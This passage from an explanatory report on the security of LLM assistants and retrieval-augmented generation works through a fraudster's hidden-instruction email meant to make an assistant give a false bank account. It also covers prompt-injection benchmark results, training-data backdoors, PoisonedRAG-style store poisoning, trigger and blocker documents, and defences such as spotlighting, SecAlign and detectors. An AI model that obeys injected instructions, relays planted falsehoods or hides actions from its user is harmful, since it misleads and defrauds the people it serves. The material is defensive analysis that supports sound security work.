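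A later paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reports that models given further training on an author's books can reproduce 85–90% of another book. Cooper rejects that figure because the measure counts matches of only five words and pools 100 answers for each excerpt, and because the prompts contain a detailed summary of the excerpt being sought. Cooper co-wrote the competing studies and so has a stake in how researchers measure extraction, but the objection about five-word matches is consistent with the OLMo results. Cooper does accept that the disputed experiments produced some genuine passages of hundreds of words.

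Famous novels are a poor guide to the risk for private text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and notes that duplication makes memorisation more likely. A bestseller appears in many copies, while a note from the company's personnel files might appear in the training data only once, if it got there at all. The risk for the note is lower but remains, because Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list rare sequences, along with duplicated ones, among those most open to extraction.

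### Errors without an attacker

Suppose an employee asks the standalone chatbot how much parental leave the company offers. The model has never read the company's policy, but it has read many other employers' policies and can easily produce a figure. It assigns each token a probability based on how well the token fits the text so far, without checking the figure against the company's rules, so a wrong answer can sound exactly like a right one.

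This is usually called hallucination. Instruction-hierarchy training does not address it, because no instructions conflict. The employee may plan several months around the wrong figure.

### What limits the harm, and when the limits fail

In most of these attacks the attacker is also the user, so she corrupts only her own conversation, and the next conversation starts from the unaltered system prompt. The standalone chatbot has no access to colleagues' current records, so even an employee who takes complete control of it can reach only the system prompt, her own messages and whatever the model memorised in training.

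A model that reads only its prompt can still be attacked if someone else writes the user's message. Some chat services accept a prompt as part of a web address, so a link can open the chat with a question already filled in. When an employee clicks such a link from an attacker, the attacker's words enter her conversation with the same authority as her own. If the service submits the prompt automatically, she has no chance to read it first. The attacker can do little more than mislead her if the model has no other data, but the same link is far more dangerous if the assistant can also read her email.

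Developers sometimes put a database password or a customer's details in the system prompt. A leaked prompt does little damage if it contains only guidance about tone, but a leaked password can give the user access to live records that the model never held. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend keeping secrets out of prompts and treating any prompt as text that users may recover.

Poisoned training data can affect a model beyond a single user or session. An attacker publishes text in the hope that a provider will train on it, perhaps to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025 suggested that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. The attacker doesn't have to use the company's chatbot, and the backdoor is present for every user. Because the backdoor is in the model's parameters,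 starting a new conversation doesn't remove it, and the company has no document to delete. The company has to either wait for the provider to retrain the model or switch to another one.

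## Instructions hidden in retrieved documents

When the company switches the document store back on, the prompt again contains text by people other than the developer and the user. Any of them can attempt indirect prompt injection by leaving an instruction where the search may find it. Xu and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with establishing this route of attack in 2023. BIPIA, an early benchmark, classified the attacks by task, goal and position in the text. Both are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced the models of that time and attackers have changed their methods.

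### One email and whose authority it uses

Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails a company's purchasing address about a late delivery. Under the signature, in white text on a white background, the fraudster instructs AI assistants to answer any question about paying this supplier with a new bank account number and not to mention the old one. A month later, a purchasing clerk asks the company's AI assistant which account to use.

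| Step | What happens | Whose authority makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The mail server accepts the email | The fraudster's, which is only the right that anyone has to write to the address |
| Acquisition and indexing | A program copies the email, extracts its text and indexes the chunks | The company's, through the program's access to the mailbox |
| Search | The clerk's question brings up the chunk with the hidden sentence | The clerk's, because she may read purchasing emails |
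| Prompt assembly | Software puts the chunk in the same window as the system prompt | The developer's |
| Answer | The model gives the new account number | The developer's or the clerk's, which the model wrongly extends to the fraudster's sentence |
| Payment | The clerk pays the fraudster | The clerk's own, as someone who can approve payments |

The fraudster has permission only for the first step, sending the email, because the mail server has to accept messages from strangers. A correct authorisation filter then lets the chunk through because the clerk has the right to read it. Getting a hostile chunk to the top of the search results can take some skill, but an email that names the supplier and mentions payment already resembles the clerk's question.

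Text extraction removes any sign that the sentence was invisible in the clerk's mail program, which would look suspicious to anyone who discovered it. In the index, the sentence is plain text like the rest of the email. The company may still record who sent the message, but the sender's identity has no reliable effect on the answer unless the software acts on that record.

The fraudster could also have stated a false account number without including an instruction. The model might then report both that number and the genuine one from older emails. An instruction, such as the one here to leave out the old number, can affect how the model treats the other chunks. If the assistant can do more than answer questions, the attack may not need the clerk. In EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a malicious email could make the assistant leak data without any action by the user.

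### Is this stored injection under a new name?

An experienced web developer could reasonably say that none of this is new. The supplier's email works like the SQL that a user could save in Admidio, or the script in a stored comment. In each case, one person saves text that later takes effect and harms another.

Prompt injection also seems to have the same cause as SQL injection. In both cases, a program mixes someone else's text with its own instructions and passes the result to an interpreter. On this view, a language model is another interpreter, and developers only need to find its equivalent of the parameterised query. SQL injection, too, did great damage for years before safe methods became the default.

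In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a reply, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He agrees that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, and gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's software to approve the candidate. But he disputes the expectation that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way.

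One argument is that language models, unlike databases, don't distinguish instructions from data. A database engine executes instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, and parameterised queries enforce this distinction. A language model only predicts the next token. Detectors, special training and markers around retrieved text are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

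David C therefore prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy that, unlike Hardy's compiler, nobody can fully repair. Tymshare could have fixed the compiler by giving it a separate capability for each file, but nothing inside a model guarantees that it will act for the right party, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and to avoid language models where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, similarly warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers cannot solve the problem once and move on.

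The NCSC's argument is based on how current models work, and David C says only that a complete fix may never come. Someone could still design a model that processes instructions and data separately. For now, companies have to choose among models whose training makes them less likely to follow instructions hidden in a document but doesn't rule it out.

As with stored injection, the danger arises at the point where a program uses stored text, so the assistant's developers have to treat every chunk as untrusted, including one that entered the store years ago through another department's software. The rule of giving a program only the permissions it needs also applies.

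A defender who expects an equivalent of escaping will probably draw up a list of dangerous phrases, but David C points out that an attacker has infinite ways to rephrase them. If the defender expects an equivalent of parsing instead, they may test a fix once and assume the problem is solved, although new wording or a model update can undo the fix.

The comparison with a confused deputy also has a gap, because it draws attention to privileged actions, which designs such as CaMeL can restrict. In the clerk's case, the assistant takes no forbidden action. It does its job of answering questions about suppliers but gets one answer wrong. Removing its permission to send emails or change records would not protect the clerk, because the loss depends on her authority to pay and her trust in the answer.

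### What has turned up on the web and in real email

Researchers can search the public web for hidden instructions far more easily than they can search private mailboxes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 collection for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. They checked the matches by hand, reviewing similar ones in groups, and confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two additional sources brought the total to 15,387 instances.

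Few of these resemble the fraudster's email. Site owners wrote about 80% of the instances in the main collection. Outsiders wrote the rest, with 17.6% of the collection appearing in material such as job advertisements and 1.8% in comments and posts. Across all the sources, about 4,000 instances were meant to protect content from AI programs, 3,000 to identify them and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation in AI answers.

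About 87% of all injection instances were invisible to a human reader, many because they were in parts of a page's code that browsers do not display. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time.

The figure of eight pages per million is a minimum, because the search could find only known phrases and would miss most attacks in other languages. It also covers public pages, so the company may learn little from it about its purchasing mailbox.

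Google ran a similar search on successive monthly collections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that malicious instances rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company that published its own findings the same week, saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for AI agents that can spend money. According to @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026), the few attempts at data theft that Google found were crude, and many looked like experiments by the site's author.

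The evidence from email is thinner and easy to misread. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) explains that phishers used invisible characters, of a kind known for hiding instructions to AI models, to break up words that email filters look for. Microsoft's detections of these ordinary phishing messages rose from roughly 21,000 on 8 February to over 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026).

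Other phishers target AI without giving it instructions. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes emails padded with a newsletter or an entire romance novel in tiny type, intended to make an AI-based filter classify the whole message as harmless. Sublime Security, which reported the method, had seen a few dozen cases in one week and none that worked.

The closest match to the clerk's case dates from October 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. Attackers are evidently trying this, but one vendor's finding doesn't show how common such text is in a company's email.

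### How often the instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the injected instructions that the study had found. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of runs when given plain text and in 1.1% when given the page's HTML, probably because the markup showed that the instruction was in a hidden part of the page. The company's acquisition program stores supplier emails as plain text, the riskier of these two formats.

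Small models did worst, at 8.0% on plain text. In six runs, a model flagged the malicious instruction but still followed it, so a warning in the answer does not prove that the attack failed.

Nobody had adapted those injections to the models under test. People competing for prize money do adapt their attacks, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. The models worked as agents, which means they could use tools as well as write answers. Each participant controlled one piece of text, such as an email or part of a web page, that the agent would read during an innocent task.

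In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5% of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. The rates were higher when counted by scenario, because participants eventually succeeded in all 37 scenarios against Gemini and in 13 (35.1%) against Opus.

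Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, and attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. If each hostile email had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and in 24 scenarios every attempt on Opus failed. Still, a low success rate per attempt is only limited reassurance, because emails cost nothing to send.

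The competition also showed that testing with fixed attacks can miss weaknesses that adaptive attackers find. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them unchanged against every model. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, 0% worked on Opus. Opus would therefore have scored perfectly on a test built from those attacks, even though participants who could revise their text succeeded against it. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

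*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested newer models, from early 2026, against hostile text written by a language model. The attacking model had up to five tries at each of 215 scenarios in business software such as Gmail and Salesforce. Its attacks exploited vagueness in the user's request, for example by inserting a note that account summaries should now go to a different address. They avoided open commands to ignore earlier instructions.

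These attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. Explicit limits in the user's request helped greatly against some of them. When the request said to update only the description, two kinds of attack that depended on exceeding such limits succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model.

| Test | Source of the hostile text | One trial | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
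|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | The live web, unchanged | One page summary | 0.6% (medium-sized and closed models) | 4.2% (small models) |
| Dziemian and colleagues, replay | Past successes, unchanged | One attack | 2.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 53% (Qwen3 VL 235B) |
| Dziemian and colleagues, live | People who revise their attacks | One attempt | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
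| Dziemian and colleagues, live | People who revise their attacks | One scenario, any number of attempts | 35.1% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 100% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Dingeto and Leeney | A model that revises its attacks | One scenario, up to five tries | 32% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 81% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

The rows measure different things, so the higher rates for 2026 models do not mean that models have become weaker. Dingeto and Leeney treat their rates as upper bounds because they count results by scenario, include partial successes and had filtered the scenarios with one of the models they tested. Dziemian and colleagues also treat theirs as upper bounds, because their participants could read the conversation and knew which action to cause, whereas the fraudster has to guess what the clerk will ask and what the system prompt contains.

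The benefit of adaptation in an automated attack is less certain. In a smaller test of 96 scenarios, Dingeto and Leeney found that retrying raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Revising the text in response to feedback added another 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to +21, so the true benefit could be zero.

The ranking of models will also soon be out of date. Of the fixed attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which Dziemian and colleagues added for the replay, and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, had rerun it several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

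### What model-level defences do and cost

A company can try to make the model less likely to follow instructions in retrieved text by marking that text, choosing a model trained to ignore such instructions, or screening chunks with a detector.

Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, is the easiest to add because it changes only the prompt. The developer marks every retrieved chunk and tells the model to treat marked text as material to read, never as instructions. The mark can be a pair of tags around the chunk, a special character between its words, or an encoding of the whole text. David C notes that Microsoft found marking makes injection harder, and that even simple XML tags can help.

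Each form has a drawback. Putting a character between words adds tokens to every request, and only a capable model can read encoded text without making extra mistakes. Tags add almost no overhead, but an attacker who guesses them can close the marked section early and write what looks like the developer's text. Such imitation works in practice, as fake syntax and delimiters were among the three most successful strategies in Dziemian and colleagues' replay, at around 30%. Developers can choose unpredictable tags for each request, but these only help if the model doesn't follow instructions inside them.

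StruQ and SecAlign train the model to respect a separation between instructions and data. Dingeto and Leeney describe StruQ as making this separation when the software encodes the input. The software uses reserved markers to put the developer's request and the retrieved text in different sections, and deletes any of these markers that occur in the retrieved text. The model then trains on examples in which the data section contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

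SecAlign trains on pairs of answers to the same input. Let x be a prompt whose retrieved text contains an injection, y⁺ an answer that does what the user asked, and y⁻ an answer that obeys the injection. Training raises the ratio

p(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁻ | x)

so the model learns from the wrong answer as well as the right one. The ratio can become very large, but p(y⁻ | x) does not reach zero, and an attacker can search for an input on which the training had less effect.

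Both methods require access to the model's parameters. A company that rents a model has to rely on the provider's training, including any instruction-hierarchy training that teaches the model to give text from tools the lowest priority. A company that runs its own open-weight model can apply these methods, but it has to pay for the training and repeat it when it changes models. It also has to check that the model can still use documents properly. For example, a policy page may contain instructions to employees, which the assistant should report without following them itself.

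Participants broke all 13 models in the competition, including Meta's SecAlign-70B. Dziemian and colleagues describe the open-weight models, which include SecAlign-70B, as generally less robust. These results are weak evidence against SecAlign-70B's training, because the competition did not include the same model without that training.

A detector is a separate program that examines a chunk before the answering model reads it. The simplest detectors look for known phrases and raise many false alarms. In Khodayari and colleagues' main collection, only 43% of the phrase matches were real injections. Google had the same problem in its early experiments, where most matches came from research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. If a company indexes its own security training pages, such a filter would probably block them.

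Trained classifiers can do better. Dingeto and Leeney trained a small one, AgentRedGuard, on 660 hostile and 3,070 harmless examples. It reads up to 512 tokens at a time, enough for a typical chunk, and ran in about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It cut the attack success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points on three models. It flagged none of the harmless text from real use and 0.2% of the artificial harmless text. At a rate of 0.2%, a company that indexes 10,000 emails a day would hide about 20 harmless ones from its assistant daily.

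Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, which sells connections between AI agents and business software, and they tested their own detector on their own benchmark. They kept some integrations and types of attack out of the training data, and the detector still worked on these unfamiliar cases. But it learns surface features, such as a false audit-log heading, and an attacker who can probe the detector may be able to avoid them.

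Nouyep and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have defeated perplexity-based detectors, which flag text that a language model rates as improbable. Such detectors have little basis for flagging fluent business prose. More generally, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence in place, bypass defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking.

A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still be worth having, because most of the hidden text found so far is crude and several partial defences together can make an attack take longer. David C recommends logging the system's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the failed attempts may appear in the logs before one succeeds. In the purchasing clerk's case, the company could also remove any text invisible to human readers from an email before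 indexing it. This would have stopped the sentence written in white, but it wouldn't stop the same sentence if it were written in black.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

Retrieved text can change a model's behaviour even if nobody has planted an instruction in it. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), cited by Nouyep and colleagues, found that retrieval increased unsafe outputs in eight of 11 models, even when the retrieved documents were safe. An, Zhang and Dredze asked the models 5,592 harmful questions that a model should refuse, covering 16 categories such as malware and misinformation.

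Each model answered once without documents and once with the five most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, retrieved with BM25, and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. In a third version, the models could also use what they had learned in training, but this made almost no difference. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe. The "eight of 11" result comes from this overall comparison, which includes some unsafe documents.

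To separate the effect of the documents, An and colleagues had two models check the paragraphs and counted a set of five as unsafe if both judged any paragraph in it to be unsafe. Only 5.3% of the sets were. These are the shares of unsafe answers for five of the models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
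| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

The safe-document results support the main finding. Nine of the 11 models gave more unsafe answers with safe documents than with none. The increase was more than two percentage points for eight of them and very small for the ninth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemma-7B's low figure is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the model was poor at using documents and refused 22.2% of harmless questions in a separate test.

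An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers to see how harmless paragraphs could lead to them. Sometimes the model repurposed the information. For example, one model used a passage about police tracking vehicles with GPS to produce advice on evading pursuit. In other cases the model added harmful knowledge from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

An and colleagues suggest that models may fail to refuse because safety training mostly uses questions without documents, and a request to summarise sources differs from those examples. Adding even one document could change a model's behaviour markedly, and adding more generally made it less safe. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, and An and colleagues leave the internal mechanism to future work.

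The study did not test indirect prompt injection. It examined users who ask harmful questions, using documents with no planted commands and models from 2024 or earlier. The near-constant result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that a provider can avoid most of the effect. But a company can't assume that a model's safety scores without documents will hold once it adds retrieval, even if its document store is clean.

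Testing attacks on the model alone also doesn't show which attacks will work on the whole system. An and colleagues used an automated method to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when the prompt contained no documents. Most of those strings failed once the prompt also contained retrieved paragraphs. Strings developed with documents in the prompt worked better, but lost some of their effect because adding a string to the question also changed which paragraphs the system retrieved. The company therefore has to test its assistant with retrieval running and with documents like its own in the store.

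## False or disruptive documents that win the search

A planted document can do harm without containing any instructions. The fraudster who wrote to the purchasing address could state that the supplier has a new bank account, and the assistant might pass this on because it is designed to relay what documents say. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text does not help here, since there is no command to ignore.

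### Two conditions for a planted text

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, present what they call the first attack of this kind on RAG. An attacker chooses a target question Q and a false answer R, then adds texts to the store so that the system answers Q with R. Let D be the genuine texts, Γ the planted ones, and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) the k texts that the search returns for Q. A planted text P has to meet two conditions:

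Retrieval: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)

Generation: LLM(Q; P) = R

The first condition is that P ranks in the top k. The second is that the model answers R when P is the only text it receives. Testing P alone is a simplification, because P normally shares the prompt with other chunks, but a text that doesn't make the model answer R on its own is unlikely to do so alongside them.

The two conditions can conflict. Suppose the company gives 16 weeks of parental leave and an attacker wants the assistant to say 26. The question has the embedding (4, 3, 0), as before, and the search returns two chunks. The last three rows are texts the attacker might add, one at a time.

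| Text | Embedding | Cosine | In the top two? | Says 26 weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy page on parental leave | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 | Yes | No |
| Policy page on annual leave | (6, 2, 3) | 0.86 | Yes, unless a planted text displaces it | No |
| Planted: the question repeated | (4, 3, 0) | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| Planted: the false statement | (0, 4, 3) | 0.48 | No | Yes |
| Planted: the question, then the false statement | (4, 4, 2) | 0.93 | Yes | Yes |

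Zou and colleagues build each planted text from two such parts. A language model writes the first, a false passage of about 30 words that serves the generation condition. The second serves the retrieval condition, and its content depends on what the attacker knows. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the embedding model and just uses the question, as in the last row. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the embedding model's parameters and can search for wording that moves the text's embedding closer to the question's. The white-box setting is plausible because some products, such as NVIDIA's ChatRTX, use a public embedding model by default.

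### What the experiments found

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public question sets, with stores of 2.7 million texts (Natural Questions), 5.2 million (HotpotQA) and 8.8 million (MS-MARCO). They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and planted five texts per question, the same number that the search returned. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the black-box attack succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of LLaMA-2, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

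A larger store gave little protection. In a further test on 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. A planted text only has to outrank the texts that resemble the question, and even a very large store has few of those.

Both parts of the planted text mattered on Natural Questions. The question alone was retrieved every time but produced the false answer for only 3% of the questions. The false statement alone filled 48% of the retrieved places and succeeded for 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA, though, the false statement alone succeeded every time. Zou and colleagues also tried planting an instruction to give the false answer, which worked for 62% of Natural Questions and 93% of HotpotQA. The false statement alone did slightly better on both, although the instruction filled more of the retrieved places on Natural Questions (73%). On MS-MARCO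 the instruction did better, at 71% against 57%.

These success rates come with a large qualification. With five planted texts and five places, the model usually saw nothing except false texts, and it is hardly surprising that it believed them. A second experiment is more informative. Here Zou and colleagues fixed how many of the five retrieved texts were false:

| Question set | One of five | Three of five | Five of five |
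|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 84% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 78% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 84% | 99% |

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the method works only when false texts outnumber those with the correct answer. This claim looks too strong, although the one-of-five column doesn't quite refute it, since the four genuine texts may not contain the answer. On HotpotQA, the system answered 80% of the questions correctly before the attack, and one false text then succeeded for 54%, so at least 34% of the questions must be in both groups. Unless the model answered many of those from its training, a single false text beat at least one correct text fairly often.

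In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, the nearest thing to an independent replication, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) planted one text among ten passages from Google Search. The attack succeeded for 37% of Natural Questions with Mistral-7B and 38% with Llama-2-7B. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the rates were 80% and 76%, possibly because the models knew less about the news to begin with. Without retrieval, Mistral answered 30% of Natural Questions but only 8% of the news questions. If so, the company is more exposed to this attack, because no model learned its leave policy or its suppliers' accounts in training.

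All these models are several generations old, so the rates should not be read as estimates for current ones. Xu and colleagues cite one test on somewhat newer models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, in which planted texts shifted the stance of answers on controversial topics. The attack scored 0.49 and 0.48 on that test's own measure, and they warn against ranking these scores beside PoisonedRAG's 97%. A current model might detect and report a conflict between two chunks more often, but it still cannot determine which of two account numbers is right unless the prompt contains information that settles it.

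The attack also sometimes failed because the language model that wrote the false passages set them "in an alternate universe" or mentioned the correct answer in passing, and the answering model responded to these clues. A person writing the passages would probably avoid these mistakes. When people checked the results for GPT-4 on Natural Questions by hand, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

### Triggers, whole topics and refusals

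PoisonedRAG needs a separate set of texts for each question. Other attacks aim at a different range of questions, or at a different result.

A trigger attack makes a planted document rank highly only when the question contains a signal that the attacker has chosen, such as a name or a topic. Xu and colleagues describe two attacks, BadRAG and AIP, that use natural wording as the trigger, and a third that builds the association into the embedding model during further training. The document does not appear for other questions, so a company that tests its assistant with a sample of everyday questions is unlikely to notice it. Even the PoisonedRAG texts, which have no such trigger, rarely appeared for other questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that they had not targeted, only 0.3% retrieved a planted text from the black-box attack, and none of the answers changed.

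At the other extreme, an attacker may want one document to be retrieved for many questions whose wording the attacker doesn't know. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) showed that a small number of optimised passages can do this, even for questions not used in the optimisation. The passages were meaningless strings of characters. When Zou and colleagues tried the method on Natural Questions, the passages filled almost every retrieved place but produced the chosen false answer only 1% of the time, because they didn't state it.

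*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) attaches the attacker's message to text optimised to appear in search results. In a case study, the message was hostile to Harry Potter, the subject of the questions. Ten ordinary passages with the message came up for 5% of the questions, and ten optimised ones for 65%. Answers that had been positive or neutral often turned negative. The attacker can build the passages once from public data and use them against other document stores. The passages often remained effective after chunking, even when it merged them with harmless text. The optimisation relies on access to an embedding model's parameters.

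Little defence research addresses attacks this broad. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 of 64 attack papers concern questions or records that the attacker doesn't know in advance, compared with two of 56 defence papers. Both of those defence papers are about protecting private documents from disclosure, so by this classification no defence paper is mainly about false answers to unforeseen questions.

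Some attackers may only want to stop a system from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) shows that a single "blocker" document can make a system refuse a given question. The method it introduces needs no inside knowledge, because the attacker adjusts the document based on the system's replies to queries. The resulting documents are easy to detect. It is not known whether one document could block a whole class of questions, or what happens if the document store changes between the attacker's tests and the document's insertion, as a live mailbox would.

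A refusal harms the purchasing clerk less than a false account number, but it is harder to recognise as an attack because an assistant that says it cannot find the answer looks careful. The same paper points out that existing safety and trustworthiness metrics don't measure resistance to jamming.

### Could it happen to the company?

The experiments assume that the attacker can put texts into the store. Ward and Harguess list insecure upload forms and legitimate submission channels as an outsider's likely ways in. At the company, the legitimate channel is the purchasing mailbox. If a stranger emails a false statement about parental leave, a working authorisation filter shows it only to the purchasing department, because nobody else may read those emails. Other staff still get the policy page. The filter does not help against a false email about the supplier's bank account, because the people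 who ask about the account are allowed to read that email. A dishonest editor of the policy pages could show false statements to all staff.

The number of genuine documents on the subject also matters. Zou and colleagues tried to dilute the false texts by retrieving 50 texts instead of five. About 90% of the retrieved texts were then genuine, but the attack still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions. It succeeded more often when they planted more than five false texts. Company archives may offer even less dilution. A well-run archive has one page on parental leave and perhaps two emails that mention a supplier's account, and removing duplicates leaves fewer genuine texts to outnumber a false one.

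It is less clear how a better search affects poisoning. Many systems now combine embeddings with lexical search, then reorder the candidates with a second model. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) call such hybrid search the mainstream approach but don't test its effect on poisoning. It would probably weaken attacks that exploit the quirks of a single embedding model but do little against a text that repeats the question, because that text matches on words as well as on meaning.

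There is some indirect evidence for this. The black-box attack succeeded 95% to 97% of the time on Natural Questions with three different embedding models. Zou and colleagues also tested it against CRAG, in which a separate model judges the relevance of retrieved texts before the answering model uses them, and it succeeded 74% to 78% of the time. A relevance check removes some poisoned texts, but a false text about the right subject is still relevant, so a reordering model that scores relevance would probably let it through too. The attack's success rate was lowest, at 52% to 72%, against an agent that chose its own searches.

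The attacker needs only a rough guess at the question. When Zou and colleagues reworded each target question before the search, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The fraudster can predict fairly well what a purchasing clerk will ask about paying a supplier.

### Search spam and poisoned training data

Store poisoning resembles two better-known practices. People have long manipulated web search engines to move their own pages up the results, and attackers can publish text in the hope that a provider will train a model on it.

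| | Search-engine spam | Store poisoning | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text must get to | The top results of a public search engine | One organisation's store, and the top k for a question | A provider's training data |
| When it takes effect | When the search engine has indexed and ranked the page | When the store next indexes new documents | When the provider trains and releases a model |
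| Who is exposed | Anyone who searches | People who may read the document | Every user of the model |
| How to undo it | Demote or remove the page | Delete the document and its chunks | Retrain or replace the model |

For an assistant that searches the web, the first two columns merge. Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who sets up websites and uses the usual ranking tricks to get them retrieved. They also mention that Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable pages, without any attack. Public search engines have an advantage over the company, though, because their operators have years of practice in resisting spam and an attacker is unlikely to capture all the top results. The company has probably never had to defend its own index against a hostile document.

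Poisoning a store takes little effort. Zou and colleagues needed about two requests to GPT-4 for each text, and the white-box version took another 26 seconds of computing. They cite an estimate, from a study of training-data poisoning, that attackers could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles. The estimate also applies to any store that copies Wikipedia. An attacker can see the effect within minutes of the store indexing the text, while someone who poisons training data may wait months without knowing whether the text was used.

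A falsehood is also much easier to remove from a document store than from a model, provided that the company knows which document to delete. But deletion doesn't recover a payment made because of it, and it misses copies that have spread, for instance if an employee has pasted the assistant's wrong answer into a report that the store has since indexed.

### Controls at the entrance to the store

The most direct defence is to control what enters the store and record where each document came from. The company could require a second editor to approve every change to a policy page. It could also label each chunk with its source and filter searches by that label, so that questions about leave draw only on policy pages and questions about payment draw only on a register of verified accounts. An email announcing a new account would remain searchable as correspondence but could not supply the account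 number. Ordinary code can enforce this rule by checking the source, regardless of how convincing the text is.

Provenance establishes who supplied a statement, not whether it is true. A digital signature on a policy page would not stop a dishonest editor or a well-meaning employee from uploading a bad document. The rules also take work, because someone has to decide which source is authoritative for each question, and many questions have no obvious owner.

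Researchers have paid little attention to this stage, as Xu and colleagues' survey showed. Its 56 defence papers divide as follows:

| Where the main control acts | Defence papers |
|---|---|
| The store: integrity, provenance and clean-up | 4 |
| The search | 12 |
| The prompt and the answer, after the search | 21 |
| Access and confidentiality | 19 |

Two of the four papers in the first row deal with provenance. D-RAG decentralises provenance records and access control, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence. The other two, RAG-Forensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, which helps with deleting those passages but not with keeping them out.

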